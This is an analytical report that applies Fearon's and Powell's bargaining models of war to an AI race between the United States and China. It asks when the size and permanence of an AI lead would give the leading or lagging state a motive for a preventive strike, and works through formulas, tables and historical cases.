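# AI power shifts and the first strike: how the size and permanence of a lead decide which side has reason to attack

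## The question, and why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and developers in both countries are racing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose the two governments come to expect that one of them will soon lead in AI by enough to change who would win a war between them. Which would have reason to attack, and when? The state about to gain the lead might strike to keep the other from catching up, or the state about to fall behind might strike before the gap opens. Or neither might attack, because each expects to lose too much in a war.

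In this report, the leader is the state that is ahead in AI or looks set to get ahead, and the laggard is its rival. A strike is any forcible act by one against the other or its AI programme, from sabotage of a single data centre to full-scale war. A government that would never start a nuclear war may still order a cyberattack, so it matters which kind of strike a writer means.

A common answer is that a leader has reason to attack when its lead is temporary, because force will work less well once the lead fades. On this view, a permanent lead gives the laggard reason to attack instead, since its position will only get worse if it waits.

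Both the leader and the laggard may have reason to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, might push states towards war. They judged war unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Pimpale describes a Cold War precedent in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. When only the United States had usable atomic weapons, and knew that the Soviet Union was working on its own, several American hawks urged an attack. As for the laggard, Levy, in *Preventive War*, expects a declining state to resort to force more readily when it believes the shift in power is permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's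 gains would be temporary, and Levy considers that belief critical to their choice of appeasement.

But the forum essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* comes close to reversing that answer. It argues that a decisive and permanent lead for the stronger state leaves the weaker one unable to strike at all, while a tenuous lead weakens the incentive to attack. Both pairs of claims sound reasonable when stated briefly, so choosing between them requires a theory of why states fight.

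### The puzzle of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth. If both sides know this, they could agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have brought them and keep what it would have destroyed. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stops them from making that agreement, not just that one of them had something to gain by fighting.

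Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory or influence over a region. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a fifth of the value. Each side then has a half chance of getting 0.8 and a half chance of getting nothing, so war is worth 0.40 to each on average. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.40, such as 0.45 and 0.55.

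Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. In his example, two players can divide $100 or fight for all of it at even odds, at a cost of $20 each. War is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. The version in which war destroys a fraction of the prize comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and is more convenient for studying shifts in power.

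In Powell's version, p is the leader's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. The leader expects p(1 − d) from fighting and the laggard expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a deal leaves a surplus of d to share, and the bargaining range is d wide whatever the value of p. If d is 0.20 and the leader's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range moves from 0.40–0.60 to 0.64–0.84, but its width doesn't change. An unequal balance of power changes how much each side gets, so a very large AI lead gives the laggard reason to concede a great deal, but does not by itself give either side reason to fight.

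By the same reasoning, an expected shift in power can make war rational only if something also blocks a deal. A familiar account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks simply because it expects to be weaker later, omits this second condition. Fearon points out that the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has every incentive to offer concessions, now and in the future, that would make an attack not worthwhile.

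### What blocks the deal

One obstacle is private information. States know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not. Suppose that in the example each side believes it would win with probability 0.8. Because fighting destroys a fifth of the value at stake, each then expects 0.64 from war, and no division of 1 can give 0.64 to both. The two estimates have to add up to more than 1.25 before there is no deal that both sides prefer to war, so mild optimism only narrows the range of such deals.

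Two rational states in this position would gain by sharing what they know, and Fearon explained why they often cannot. A state does better in bargaining if its rival thinks it is strong, so it has a motive to exaggerate, and the rival discounts whatever it hears. Sometimes a state has a motive to hide its strength instead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians. They had no reason to believe its assurances about the quality of its army, and explaining its war plan might have ruined it.

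States can hide much about their AI capabilities. Delaney applies Fearon's theory to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and observes that satellites can help a rival estimate the capacity of a data centre but reveal little about the algorithms running inside it. Estimating a rival's capabilities is harder still when developers keep their strongest models in-house, though well-placed spies would make it easier.

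The other main obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Both states prefer some deal to fighting, but both know that one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon's example is Germany and Russia before 1914, when Russian military power was growing. Russia might have wanted to promise not to use its future strength to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, since this could have removed a reason for Germany and Austria to attack. But once Russia was stronger, it would have pursued a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it, so nobody proposed the deal. Fearon thinks this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war on its own.

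In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, whether or not the rising state plans to invade. A laggard in AI could likewise have reason to strike if it expected the leader to demand much more once the lead arrived, even if it were sure that the leader would never attack it.

A declining state can use force to secure part of what is in dispute for good while it is still strong enough, which Powell describes as locking in a share. Because the state may lose the war, this share is an expected value, which is 0.40 in the example with even odds. A state that doubts its rival's promises compares what it can lock in now with what it can trust the rival to leave it later. Powell derived a condition for how large the shift in power must be before locking in is the better choice.

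He also gave a reason to take commitment problems more seriously than private information in some of the worst cases. If private information were the only cause of war, the risk should fall as states learn about each other, but in 1939 it rose. Britain had been unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, and as it learned more, it concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. For AI, this means that inspections and better intelligence help when rivals misjudge each other, but could leave the danger unchanged or even increase it when they reveal that one side has a lead it can't credibly promise not to exploit.

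The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* uses the term for unrivalled dominance in which competitors are greatly outmatched militarily. If AI could confer such an advantage, its holder could ignore every promise it had made while gaining it, since by definition nobody could punish it for breaking them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries from such a position. According to the paper, that promise is very hard to make believable when the adversaries are confident both that the advantage is coming and that the United States would want to use it.

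A large lead is not necessarily decisive in this sense, and a temporary one is decisive only if the leader uses it to lock something in before it fades. A temporary lead may therefore be more dangerous than its length suggests, because the leader could use force to turn it into a permanent gain.

Fearon also considered whether rivals fight because some stakes cannot be divided. For example, two princes cannot both sit on the throne of Spain. He accepted the logic but doubted that it matters much in practice, because most disputes involve several issues, and states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

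Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose nobody can split the prize in the running example. War gives each side a half chance of a damaged prize, worth 0.40. A coin toss gives each a half chance of an undamaged one, worth 0.50. Both prefer the coin toss, so a peaceful deal exists, but the loser of the toss may refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it anyway. People sometimes describe supremacy in AI as a prize that only one state can hold. Powell's argument implies that even then the obstacle to peace is a lack of trust that the winner would share the benefits as promised and that the loser would let it win.

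### Preventive and preemptive attack

Levy distinguishes preventive from preemptive attacks, though writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably. A preventive attack aims to forestall an adverse shift in power. The attacker wants war now because it expects to be weaker later and fears a worse war, or a worse peace, then. A preemptive attacker would prefer no war, but it believes the other side is about to attack and wants the advantage of moving first.

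In the earlier *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy applies the distinction to any use of force, from a surgical raid to all-out war. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s was preventive because the threat was years away, while its 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was preemptive. Delaney uses "pre-emptive" for a war fought to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but by Levy's distinction that war is preventive unless the rival is also about to attack.

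Preemption has its own commitment problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In the numerical example, if whichever state strikes first wins with probability 0.7, striking first is worth 0.56 to each, and no split of a prize worth 1 can give both that much. Some peaceful splits survive as long as the first striker's chance of winning is below 0.625. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war by themselves. Even in 1914, when European leaders apparently had extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not treat that advantage as sufficient reason for war, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that such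 advantages narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other problems harder to settle.

Preventive and preemptive motives can also occur together, a combination Levy considers especially destabilising. He notes that the less time a declining state has to rearm or find allies, the more its situation resembles preemption. Both sides can also have a preventive motive. In 1941 Japan may have feared losing its regional superiority while the United States feared losing its global position to Japan. The same could be true of a leader that fears its lead will fade and a laggard that fears the lead will become permanent, at least if they disagree about how long the lead will last.

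### What the models assume

Fearon and Powell mostly treat each state as a single actor that weighs gains and losses for the whole country. This leaves out rulers who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, a mechanism Fearon considers very important in practice. It also leaves out the companies that build most advanced AI, whose interests may differ from their government's.

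The basic bargaining model also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. The models can account for this if we treat p as a belief. They then explain why a government acts on its belief, but not whether that belief is sound.

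Fearon also assumes that states do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of equal expected value. Levy cites evidence from psychology that people facing losses often prefer the gamble, which would make a declining state more willing to fight than it would be under Fearon's assumption.

The models assume that the stake can be divided, which is less restrictive than it sounds, as the coin toss shows. They also assume that no higher authority can enforce agreements between states. Delaney acknowledges that a state that breaks a treaty may lose trade and military cooperation. This slightly restrains ordinary powers, but it would no longer restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

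## How large a shift must be before war beats any deal

A state that is about to fall behind can fight now, or it can wait and accept whatever its stronger rival leaves it. How much the rival can offer it to wait depends on how far power is about to shift, and Powell derived how large the shift must be before fighting is better than even the best offer.

In Powell's model, two states divide a benefit, such as the revenue from a territory, that is worth 1 in each period. They can agree on how to split the current period's benefit, but they cannot commit to how they will split later ones. Either state can go to war, and the winner takes the whole benefit in every period from then on, less the fraction d that the fighting destroys. In the simplest case, the leader's chance of winning rises once and permanently, from p to p + Δ. This gives the laggard a reason to attack before the rise, and a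 leader whose lead will later fade can have a similar reason to attack before it does.

### The most the leader can promise

This example applies Powell's model, but the numbers are not his. Suppose two states are evenly matched today and a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. Both value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so the discount factor δ is 0.9. A benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, today. If the states fight now, each has an even chance of winning a damaged flow worth 8, so war is worth 4 to each, and peace would save the 2 that war would destroy.

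Now suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year. To prevent an attack, it must offer the laggard a deal worth at least 4. It can give up all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. But from next year it could get 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 by fighting, so it won't accept less than that. This leaves the laggard at most 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today because it starts a year from now. The best offer is therefore worth 3.52, which is less than 4, so the laggard attacks.

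Both states lose by this. If a court could enforce an equal split in every future year, each would get 5 instead of 4.

A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. If the leader's chance of winning will rise only to 0.7, it can expect 5.6 from fighting next year, so the laggard can keep up to 4.4. The best offer is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to the laggard today, well above what it would expect from war.

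To put this in symbols, let V be the value of the whole flow of benefits. Let A₀ be what the leader can lock in by fighting now, A₁ what it can lock in next period, and B₀ what the laggard can lock in now. The leader's best credible offer is 1 + δ(V − A₁), and the laggard fights if B₀ is larger. Since V equals this period's benefit plus the discounted value of the rest, 1 + δV is just V. Subtracting A₀ from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition for war:

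δA₁ − A₀ > V − (A₀ + B₀)

The left side is the shift in power, measured by how much more the leader can secure for itself. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the benefits after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the example, the surplus is 2. A rise to 0.9 produces a shift of 2.48, which exceeds the surplus, while a rise to 0.7 produces a shift of only 1.04.

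The condition does not depend on who makes the offers or in what order. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved this for a broad class of bargaining games. If the condition holds at some point on every path that avoids fighting, then every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone) involves some wasteful use of power. A better negotiating procedure cannot prevent this, because each state can always fall back on what it could get by fighting.

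Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one model of civil war, a temporarily weak government would like to buy off rebels with lasting control of their region. The rebels expect the government to take the region back once it recovers its strength, so they fight now. The logic is therefore general, but these examples do not establish how often real wars start this way. Powell concedes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the models are too general to calibrate seriously against real cases.

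### The threshold for patient states

For very patient states, the gift of a single year's benefit hardly matters beside the long future that follows. It is then enough to compare what the laggard gets in an average year. Fighting gives it (1 − p)(1 − d). Waiting gives it at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), which is what remains after the stronger leader has taken the equivalent of its own war payoff. The laggard prefers war if

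(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

Adding (p + Δ)(1 − d) to both sides turns this into (1 + Δ)(1 − d) > 1, which simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

Dividing by 1 − d shows that Δ must exceed the threshold k = d/(1 − d). This threshold does not depend on the initial odds p, which matter only because they limit how much further the leader's chance of winning can rise.

With d at 0.2, k is 0.25. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the laggard gets 0.40 by fighting now and at most 0.28 by waiting, so it fights. If the leader's chance rises only to 0.7, waiting can yield as much as 0.44, and a deal is possible. The two options are equal at 0.75, where the rise equals k.

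The more destructive the war, the larger the shift has to be. For two states that start out evenly matched:

| Fraction of benefits that war destroys (d) | Threshold (k) | Leader's chance of winning must rise above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| one third or more | 0.50 or more | no rise is large enough |

If war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake, an evenly matched laggard would not attack even if it expected the leader to become unbeatable. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make attacking worthwhile, whatever the initial balance of power.

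The table assumes that the winner of the fight keeps everything for good, so its first rows don't show that tiny shifts justify sabotage, even though sabotage destroys very little. A cyberattack that sets a rival's AI programme back by a year secures far less, so B₀ is smaller and the laggard has less to gain from attacking. Anyone applying the table has to estimate the losses from a strike and the gains it would lock in for the same operation.

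Powell acknowledges in his later chapter that the condition seems to require a very large shift, which may make it look suspect as an explanation of real conflicts. States also partly control their own power, since a state that suffers a shock can offset some of the damage by shifting spending from consumption to arms. A state behind in AI could similarly expand its other forces, in which case even a dramatic technical lead might change the odds of winning a war by less than the threshold.

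Still, preventive motives appear often in history. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is about motives and doesn't directly measure the size of the shifts. But if he is right, either large shifts were fairly common or smaller ones can also lead to war.

### Why a smaller shift can be enough

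A shift below k leaves room for a deal, but the laggard may not be able to get one. The calculation above assumes that the leader, once stronger, will take only what it could get by fighting and leave the rest to the laggard. The leader might instead use its new position to keep everything saved by avoiding war.

That is what happens in Fearon's model of preventive war. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and its rival can accept it or fight. The rising state wins a war with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability p₂ from then on. War costs the declining state a fixed amount c. From the second period, the rising state demands p₂ + c(1 − δ) of each period's benefit, which leaves its rival just willing to accept. In the first period it can concede everything, but the declining state still attacks if

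δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes the whole flow of benefits worth 20, and war costs each side 2. Fighting then destroys a fifth of the total, as before. The right side of the inequality is only 0.005, so a rise in the leader's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.54 is enough to trigger an attack. In Powell's version, where the declining state makes the offers and so can keep the surplus, the chance would have to rise to about 0.79.

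Fearon's model also treats the loss from war as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial next to an endless flow of benefits as states grow more patient. Powell considers this a disadvantage and prefers to have war destroy a fraction of the whole flow. The choice makes almost no difference in this example. If war destroys a fifth of the flow and the leader still keeps the entire surplus, a rise to 0.54 is still enough. Nearly all of the gap between 0.54 and 0.79 therefore comes from who gets the surplus. Powell finds a similar contrast in a model where concessions themselves shift power.

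The threshold k is best understood as the size of shift beyond which no credible arrangement can prevent war. For smaller shifts, peace depends on how the two states will bargain afterward. A laggard could still prefer to attack if it expects to lose a moderate amount of military power but a lot of influence over the terms of later agreements.

Fearon points out that the laggard also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no need to attack this year. But the leader knows that next year the laggard will be better off giving in than fighting at worse odds.

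He illustrates the importance of bargaining power with the 1991 war over Kuwait. In his account, the purpose of the war was to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to exert great leverage over the American economy. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia.

### Speed, patience and slow shifts

The time available for concessions also affects the threshold. Powell takes the limit for very patient states, but solving his inequality for an ordinary discount factor gives

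Δ > [k + (1 − δ)p]/δ

With even odds and d at 0.2, the shift must exceed 0.29 to cause war when δ is 0.95, 0.33 when δ is 0.9, and 0.44 when δ is 0.8. A rise in the leader's chance from 0.5 to 0.8 would cause war when δ is 0.95, but not when it is 0.9 or 0.8.

A period in this formula runs from the laggard's last chance to attack at the old odds until the new odds arrive. If that takes several years, the leader can first give the laggard several years of benefits, which are worth a lot to it. If it takes a month, the leader can give almost nothing in that time, and the threshold falls back to about 0.25. A given shift is therefore harder to settle by a deal when it happens quickly, even if both sides saw it coming long before.

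Gradual shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after a delay. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that unfold over any number of periods and found a condition that implies war in more cases than earlier work had identified. Krainin presents this as a link between the bargaining models and power transition theory, which emphasises long-term changes in the strength of nations.

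A one-period test can miss the effect of a shift that continues for years. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.04 a year for ten years, from 0.5 to 0.9. Each annual step is far below the threshold of 0.25, so a test that compares this year with next shows that a deal is possible every time. But that test assumes next year's odds will last. The leader will be able to demand more each year as its odds improve, and the laggard can see this from the start.

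If both states discount the future by 1% a year, the whole flow of benefits is worth about 100, and an immediate war is worth 40 to the laggard. The most the leader can offer over the first ten years is the entire benefit, which is worth about 9.6. Afterwards the laggard can count on at most 0.28 a year, which adds about 25.3 in today's terms. The total is under 35, less than the 40 from war, so no deal can keep the laggard at peace for the full ten years.

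Extending Powell's reasoning in this way to a total shift of Δ over n periods gives a condition for war at some point before the shift is complete:

δⁿ(p + Δ) − p > k

If states discount the future by 1% a year, war is certain in this model when a steady rise from 0.5 to 0.9 takes eighteen years or less. If they discount it by 5%, war is certain only when the rise takes three years or less. Over longer periods, the test no longer rules out a deal. Whether a shift counts as slow therefore depends on how much governments care about the distant future, and a leader who may lose office soon could care much less than the formula assumes a state does.

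A laggard that foresees a shift may still wait before attacking. If both sides know that the leader's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.5 for five years and then jump to 0.9, the laggard gains nothing by attacking at once. It can collect its share of undamaged benefits for most of that time and attack just before the jump. Several years of peace after two rivals first foresee a shift would therefore not prove that the laggard has accepted it.

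### When striking first improves the odds

So far the chance of winning has not depended on who attacks first. Suppose instead that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f. The leader then wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the laggard does.

To deter both sides from attacking, a deal must give the leader at least (p + f)(1 − d) and the laggard at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). These two minimum shares add up to (1 + 2f)(1 − d), and they exceed the whole benefit of 1 when

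2f(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing (d = 0.2), no split is stable when striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points (f > 0.125). With even odds and f at 0.1, deals are still possible, but each side's share must fall between 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.40 to 0.60 when striking first gives no advantage.

Only some kinds of offensive advantage have this effect. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, Fearon finds that the range of acceptable deals narrows but no commitment problem arises. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely, without favouring the attacker, could even make war less likely, since states that care mainly about survival would avoid the gamble.

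Where attacking does raise the chance of winning, repeated dealings do not solve the problem. States often keep agreements because cheating would lose them future cooperation. But as Fearon observes, the threat to stop cooperating is useless to a state that may not survive the first attack.

Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power, although neither side's forces need to change. If the laggard attacks today, the leader's chance of winning is p − f. If the laggard keeps negotiating, the leader can strike first and raise that chance to p + f. Holding back can therefore shift the odds against the laggard by 2f. Substituting 2f for Δ in the condition for patient states gives the inequality above. The leader faces the same problem when it decides whether to hold back.

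Powell does not combine a first-strike advantage with a lasting shift in power, but his reasoning extends to that case. The laggard can attack now with the advantage of surprise, or wait until the leader is both stronger and able to strike first. The two changes add together, so patient states fight if

Δ + 2f > k

This makes modest first-strike advantages more dangerous than they would be alone. In the earlier example, a rise in the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 left room for a deal. If there is also a first-strike advantage of only 0.05, the laggard can get 0.44 by attacking at once but no more than 0.40 by waiting.

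## How the length of the lead decides who has the motive

Powell's condition compares the balance of power before and after a single shift, which is enough if the leader keeps its lead permanently. But a leader in AI may lose its lead when the rival copies or matches its work, so the two states may have to plan for two shifts, first in the leader's favour and then against it.

Suppose there are three stages. Before the lead, the future leader would win a war with probability p. During the lead, its probability of winning is p + Δ. After the laggard has had time to catch up, it is p + Δ − ε, where ε is the erosion of the lead. Erosion is zero if the lead is permanent and equal to Δ if the lead disappears completely. Both Δ and ε depend on how fast AI improves and spreads, but for now suppose both states know them in advance.

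The calculation below extends Powell's condition to these three stages and is not one of his results. The closest published model is in *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012), where two states start without a new military technology and one or both later acquire it, at times nobody can predict exactly.

The calculation assumes that both states are very patient, so only the long run counts. It also assumes that a war settles the division of benefits for good, and that both states can attack at every stage, with no bonus for striking first.

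### When each state would strike

At the height of its lead, the leader can expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) from fighting. If it waits, the laggard will recover and could then get (1 − p − Δ + ε)(1 − d) by fighting, so it will not accept less than that. The leader can keep whatever remains, and it prefers to fight if

(p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1 − (1 − p − Δ + ε)(1 − d)

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves (1 + ε)(1 − d) > 1, or ε > d/(1 − d). The right side is the threshold k from before, so the leader strikes at its peak if the erosion exceeds k. The size of the lead drops out because the leader only cares how much of its strength it is about to lose.

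Before the lead arrives, the laggard makes the same comparison as for a permanent shift and strikes if Δ exceeds k.

Neither state has a reason to attack at any other time. The leader would rather wait for its lead to arrive than fight without it. The laggard has nothing to gain by fighting at its weakest. Once the laggard has caught up, no further shift is coming. Bas and Coe prove that this last stage is always peaceful in their model, with at most one adjustment to the existing division.

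The table applies the two rules to two states that start out evenly matched, in a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits. The threshold k is then 0.25. In each pair of numbers, the first is what a state can expect from fighting and the second is the most it can expect from waiting.

| Lead | Δ | ε | Laggard, before the lead | Leader, at its peak | Who has a motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
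| Large and permanent | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 against 0.28 | 0.72 against 0.92 | Only the laggard |
| Large, lost completely | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 against 0.08 | 0.72 against 0.60 | Both, but the laggard can act sooner |
| Large, half lost | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 against 0.28 | 0.72 against 0.76 | Only the laggard |
| Small, lost completely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 against 0.44 | 0.56 against 0.60 | Neither |

If the leader expects to lose a large lead completely, it will fight while it is ahead, because fighting is worth 0.72 to it and it could keep only 0.60 once the lead is gone. In that fight, the laggard would have a one-in-ten chance of winning a damaged prize, and that chance is worth 0.08. A laggard that foresees this attacks while the odds are still even, before the leader can use its lead.

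A leader that expects to lose only half of a large lead can keep its gains without a war. At its peak it can demand between 0.72 and 0.76 of the benefits. Once the lead has halved, the laggard could get only 0.24 by fighting, so it would accept that division. If the lead instead erodes completely, the laggard could get 0.40 by fighting and would reopen any settlement that gave it less. A leader facing complete erosion fights because it cannot make its gains last by negotiation.

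The small lead leaves room for a deal at both stages. The leader needs at least 0.56 at its peak and the laggard needs at least 0.40 at the outset, so only 0.04 is left to bargain over, compared with 0.20 if no shift were coming.

### Why a temporary lead may not reassure the laggard

The three-stage model supports the common answer that a permanent lead gives the laggard reason to attack, and that a leader may want to fight before a temporary lead fades. But the laggard still has a motive when the lead is expected to erode, because the laggard's rule contains Δ but not ε. If one successful war settles matters for good, the loser gains little from the fact that the winner would have been weaker a few years later.

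A temporary lead can be worse for the laggard than a permanent one. In the table, a laggard that waits is left with up to 0.28 if the lead is large and permanent, because the leader can accept a settlement, but with 0.08 if a large lead will vanish completely, because the leader then can't accept one. So if both states foresee this and can act on it, the laggard moves first in either case.

Bas and Coe reach a similar result with a different model. In the earlier models of Fearon and Powell, every shift favours the same state, so the declining state has no reason to expect an attack later. Bas and Coe let the balance move first one way and then the other. A state may then attack before anyone has the new technology, partly because it expects its rival to attack once the rival gets a temporary monopoly. They found parameter values for which war breaks out when neither state has the technology,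 even though peace would have held once one of them had it.

Their example is the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, but Israel was much closer to having one, which gave Egypt a preventive motive. On one recent reading, Israel feared an Egyptian strike on Dimona, its nuclear site, and attacked to forestall it. If so, the laggard's motive led to war even though the leader struck first. An advantage from striking first, which the three-stage model leaves out, can turn a laggard's preventive motive into a leader's preemptive attack. Historians dispute how much the nuclear programme mattered, as Bas and Coe acknowledge, so the case is better as an illustration than as a test.

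If the United States expected to lose most of its advantage, it would be more tempted to break a promise of restraint than if its lead were permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that rivals might expect a decisive American advantage to be temporary, so American promises would need to hold only until they caught up. A shorter promise is easier to keep in some ways, but this one would have to hold during the years when the United States had most to gain by breaking it. The promise also concerns the rivals' survival, and a state that loses its independence doesn't get it back when the technology spreads.

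A decisive and permanent lead may leave the weaker state unable to strike, as the forum essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argued, but it doesn't protect the leader while the lead is still being built. During that time, the state falling behind can still fight at the old odds and knows that it soon won't be able to.

### When force cannot make the gains last

All of this depends on the assumption that war settles a dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, consider that unrealistic. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory for either side. If both states survive, the loser can recover and reopen the dispute, so the war has not solved the commitment problem that caused it.

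Their figure counts wars in which both sides could have fought on. It does not measure how many of the settlements lasted. A negotiated peace can still transfer territory, or dismantle a weapons programme that the loser would need many years to rebuild. But the figure makes it risky to assume that a leader could turn a brief advantage into a permanent gain whenever it liked.

The length of the lead does not answer this by itself either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev note that surprise in a single engagement has sometimes ended a war, as when Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami and so won the Peloponnesian War. Japan also achieved surprise at Pearl Harbor in 1941, but this did not decide the war in the Pacific. A lead of a few months could be long enough if the leader can do something decisive with it, while several years might not be enough if the lead brings only better bargaining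 terms.

Suppose, then, that the leader can use its lead to demand more but cannot make the extra gains last. The lead begins at once, continues for T periods and then disappears completely. During those T periods the laggard can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) of each period's benefit. Afterwards it can keep up to 1 − p(1 − d), as if the lead had never happened. The first T periods make up a fraction 1 − δ^T of the value of the whole future, so on average waiting is worth at most

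1 − p(1 − d) − Δ(1 − d)(1 − δ^T)

If the laggard's own early attack would still settle matters for good, the attack is worth (1 − p)(1 − d). Comparing the two gives a new test. The laggard attacks if

Δ(1 − d)(1 − δ^T) > d

With Δ at 0.4, d at 0.2, a discount factor of 0.95 and a lead of three years, the left side is about 0.05, far below 0.2. The laggard could keep as much as 0.55 by waiting and can expect only 0.40 from fighting, so it waits out the three years. This comparison favors attacking, because it assumes the laggard can lock in an outcome by force and the leader cannot. If the laggard couldn't either, it would have even less reason to fight.

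When force can't make gains last, the leader has no reason to fight, because a victory would bring nothing that outlasts the lead. The essay's other claim, that a tenuous lead weakens the incentive to attack, is therefore correct in this case.

A lead of this kind has to last a long time before it justifies an attack. With the same numbers, the laggard would attack only if it expected the lead to last at least 20 years. If it discounted the future by 10% a year instead of 5%, 10 years would be enough, and at 1% the lead would have to last 98 years. A more patient laggard has less reason to attack here because it finds a temporary loss easier to bear, whereas in Powell's condition patience gives it more reason to attack because the loss is permanent.

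Many cases will lie somewhere between a gain that lasts for ever and one that vanishes with the lead. Suppose the leader can hold on to a fraction s of its extra gains after the laggard has caught up. The test then becomes

Δ(1 − d)[1 − δ^T(1 − s)] > d

With a three-year lead, the laggard attacks if it expects the leader to keep more than about 56% of its gains. When a lead is short, the laggard's decision therefore depends mostly on what share of its gains the leader can keep, and much less on the exact number of years.

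A leader might also make its gains last without using force. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has argued that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the model, a leader that could do this would lose its motive for war, because it would no longer expect its lead to erode. The laggard's motive would return in full, and its last good moment to act would be before the leader's AI research began to speed up.

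### What makes the leader the attacker

A laggard that sees a large shift coming and can do something about it gets a chance to attack before the leader does. So the leader can usually attack first only if the laggard has missed that chance. The laggard may have missed it because it could not find the leader's data centres or do lasting damage to them, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible at all.

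The laggard may also fail to see the shift coming. According to the same paper, policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which could reduce the risk of preventive war while making them careless about other dangers. Bas and Coe argue more generally that most new technologies change the balance of power only a little, so a state that cannot tell what the next one will be has no good reason to expect a large shift. Once one state has the technology, however, both can observe its effects.

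If the laggard does not act early, a leader that will lose all of a large lead attacks when that lead is greatest, so the common answer about temporary leads is then correct. A leader that will keep its lead permanently or lose only half of it has no reason to fight, and the laggard has to accept terms it would once have fought to avoid.

Bas and Coe's account of the Musket Wars in New Zealand fits this pattern. In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships brought muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, who then attacked southern tribes that had none. The fighting continued for almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Before the Europeans came, no tribe had reason to expect such a change in weapons, so the southern tribes had no cause to strike early. The tribes with muskets could expect others to get them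 soon, and Bas and Coe argue that this explains the timing of their attacks.

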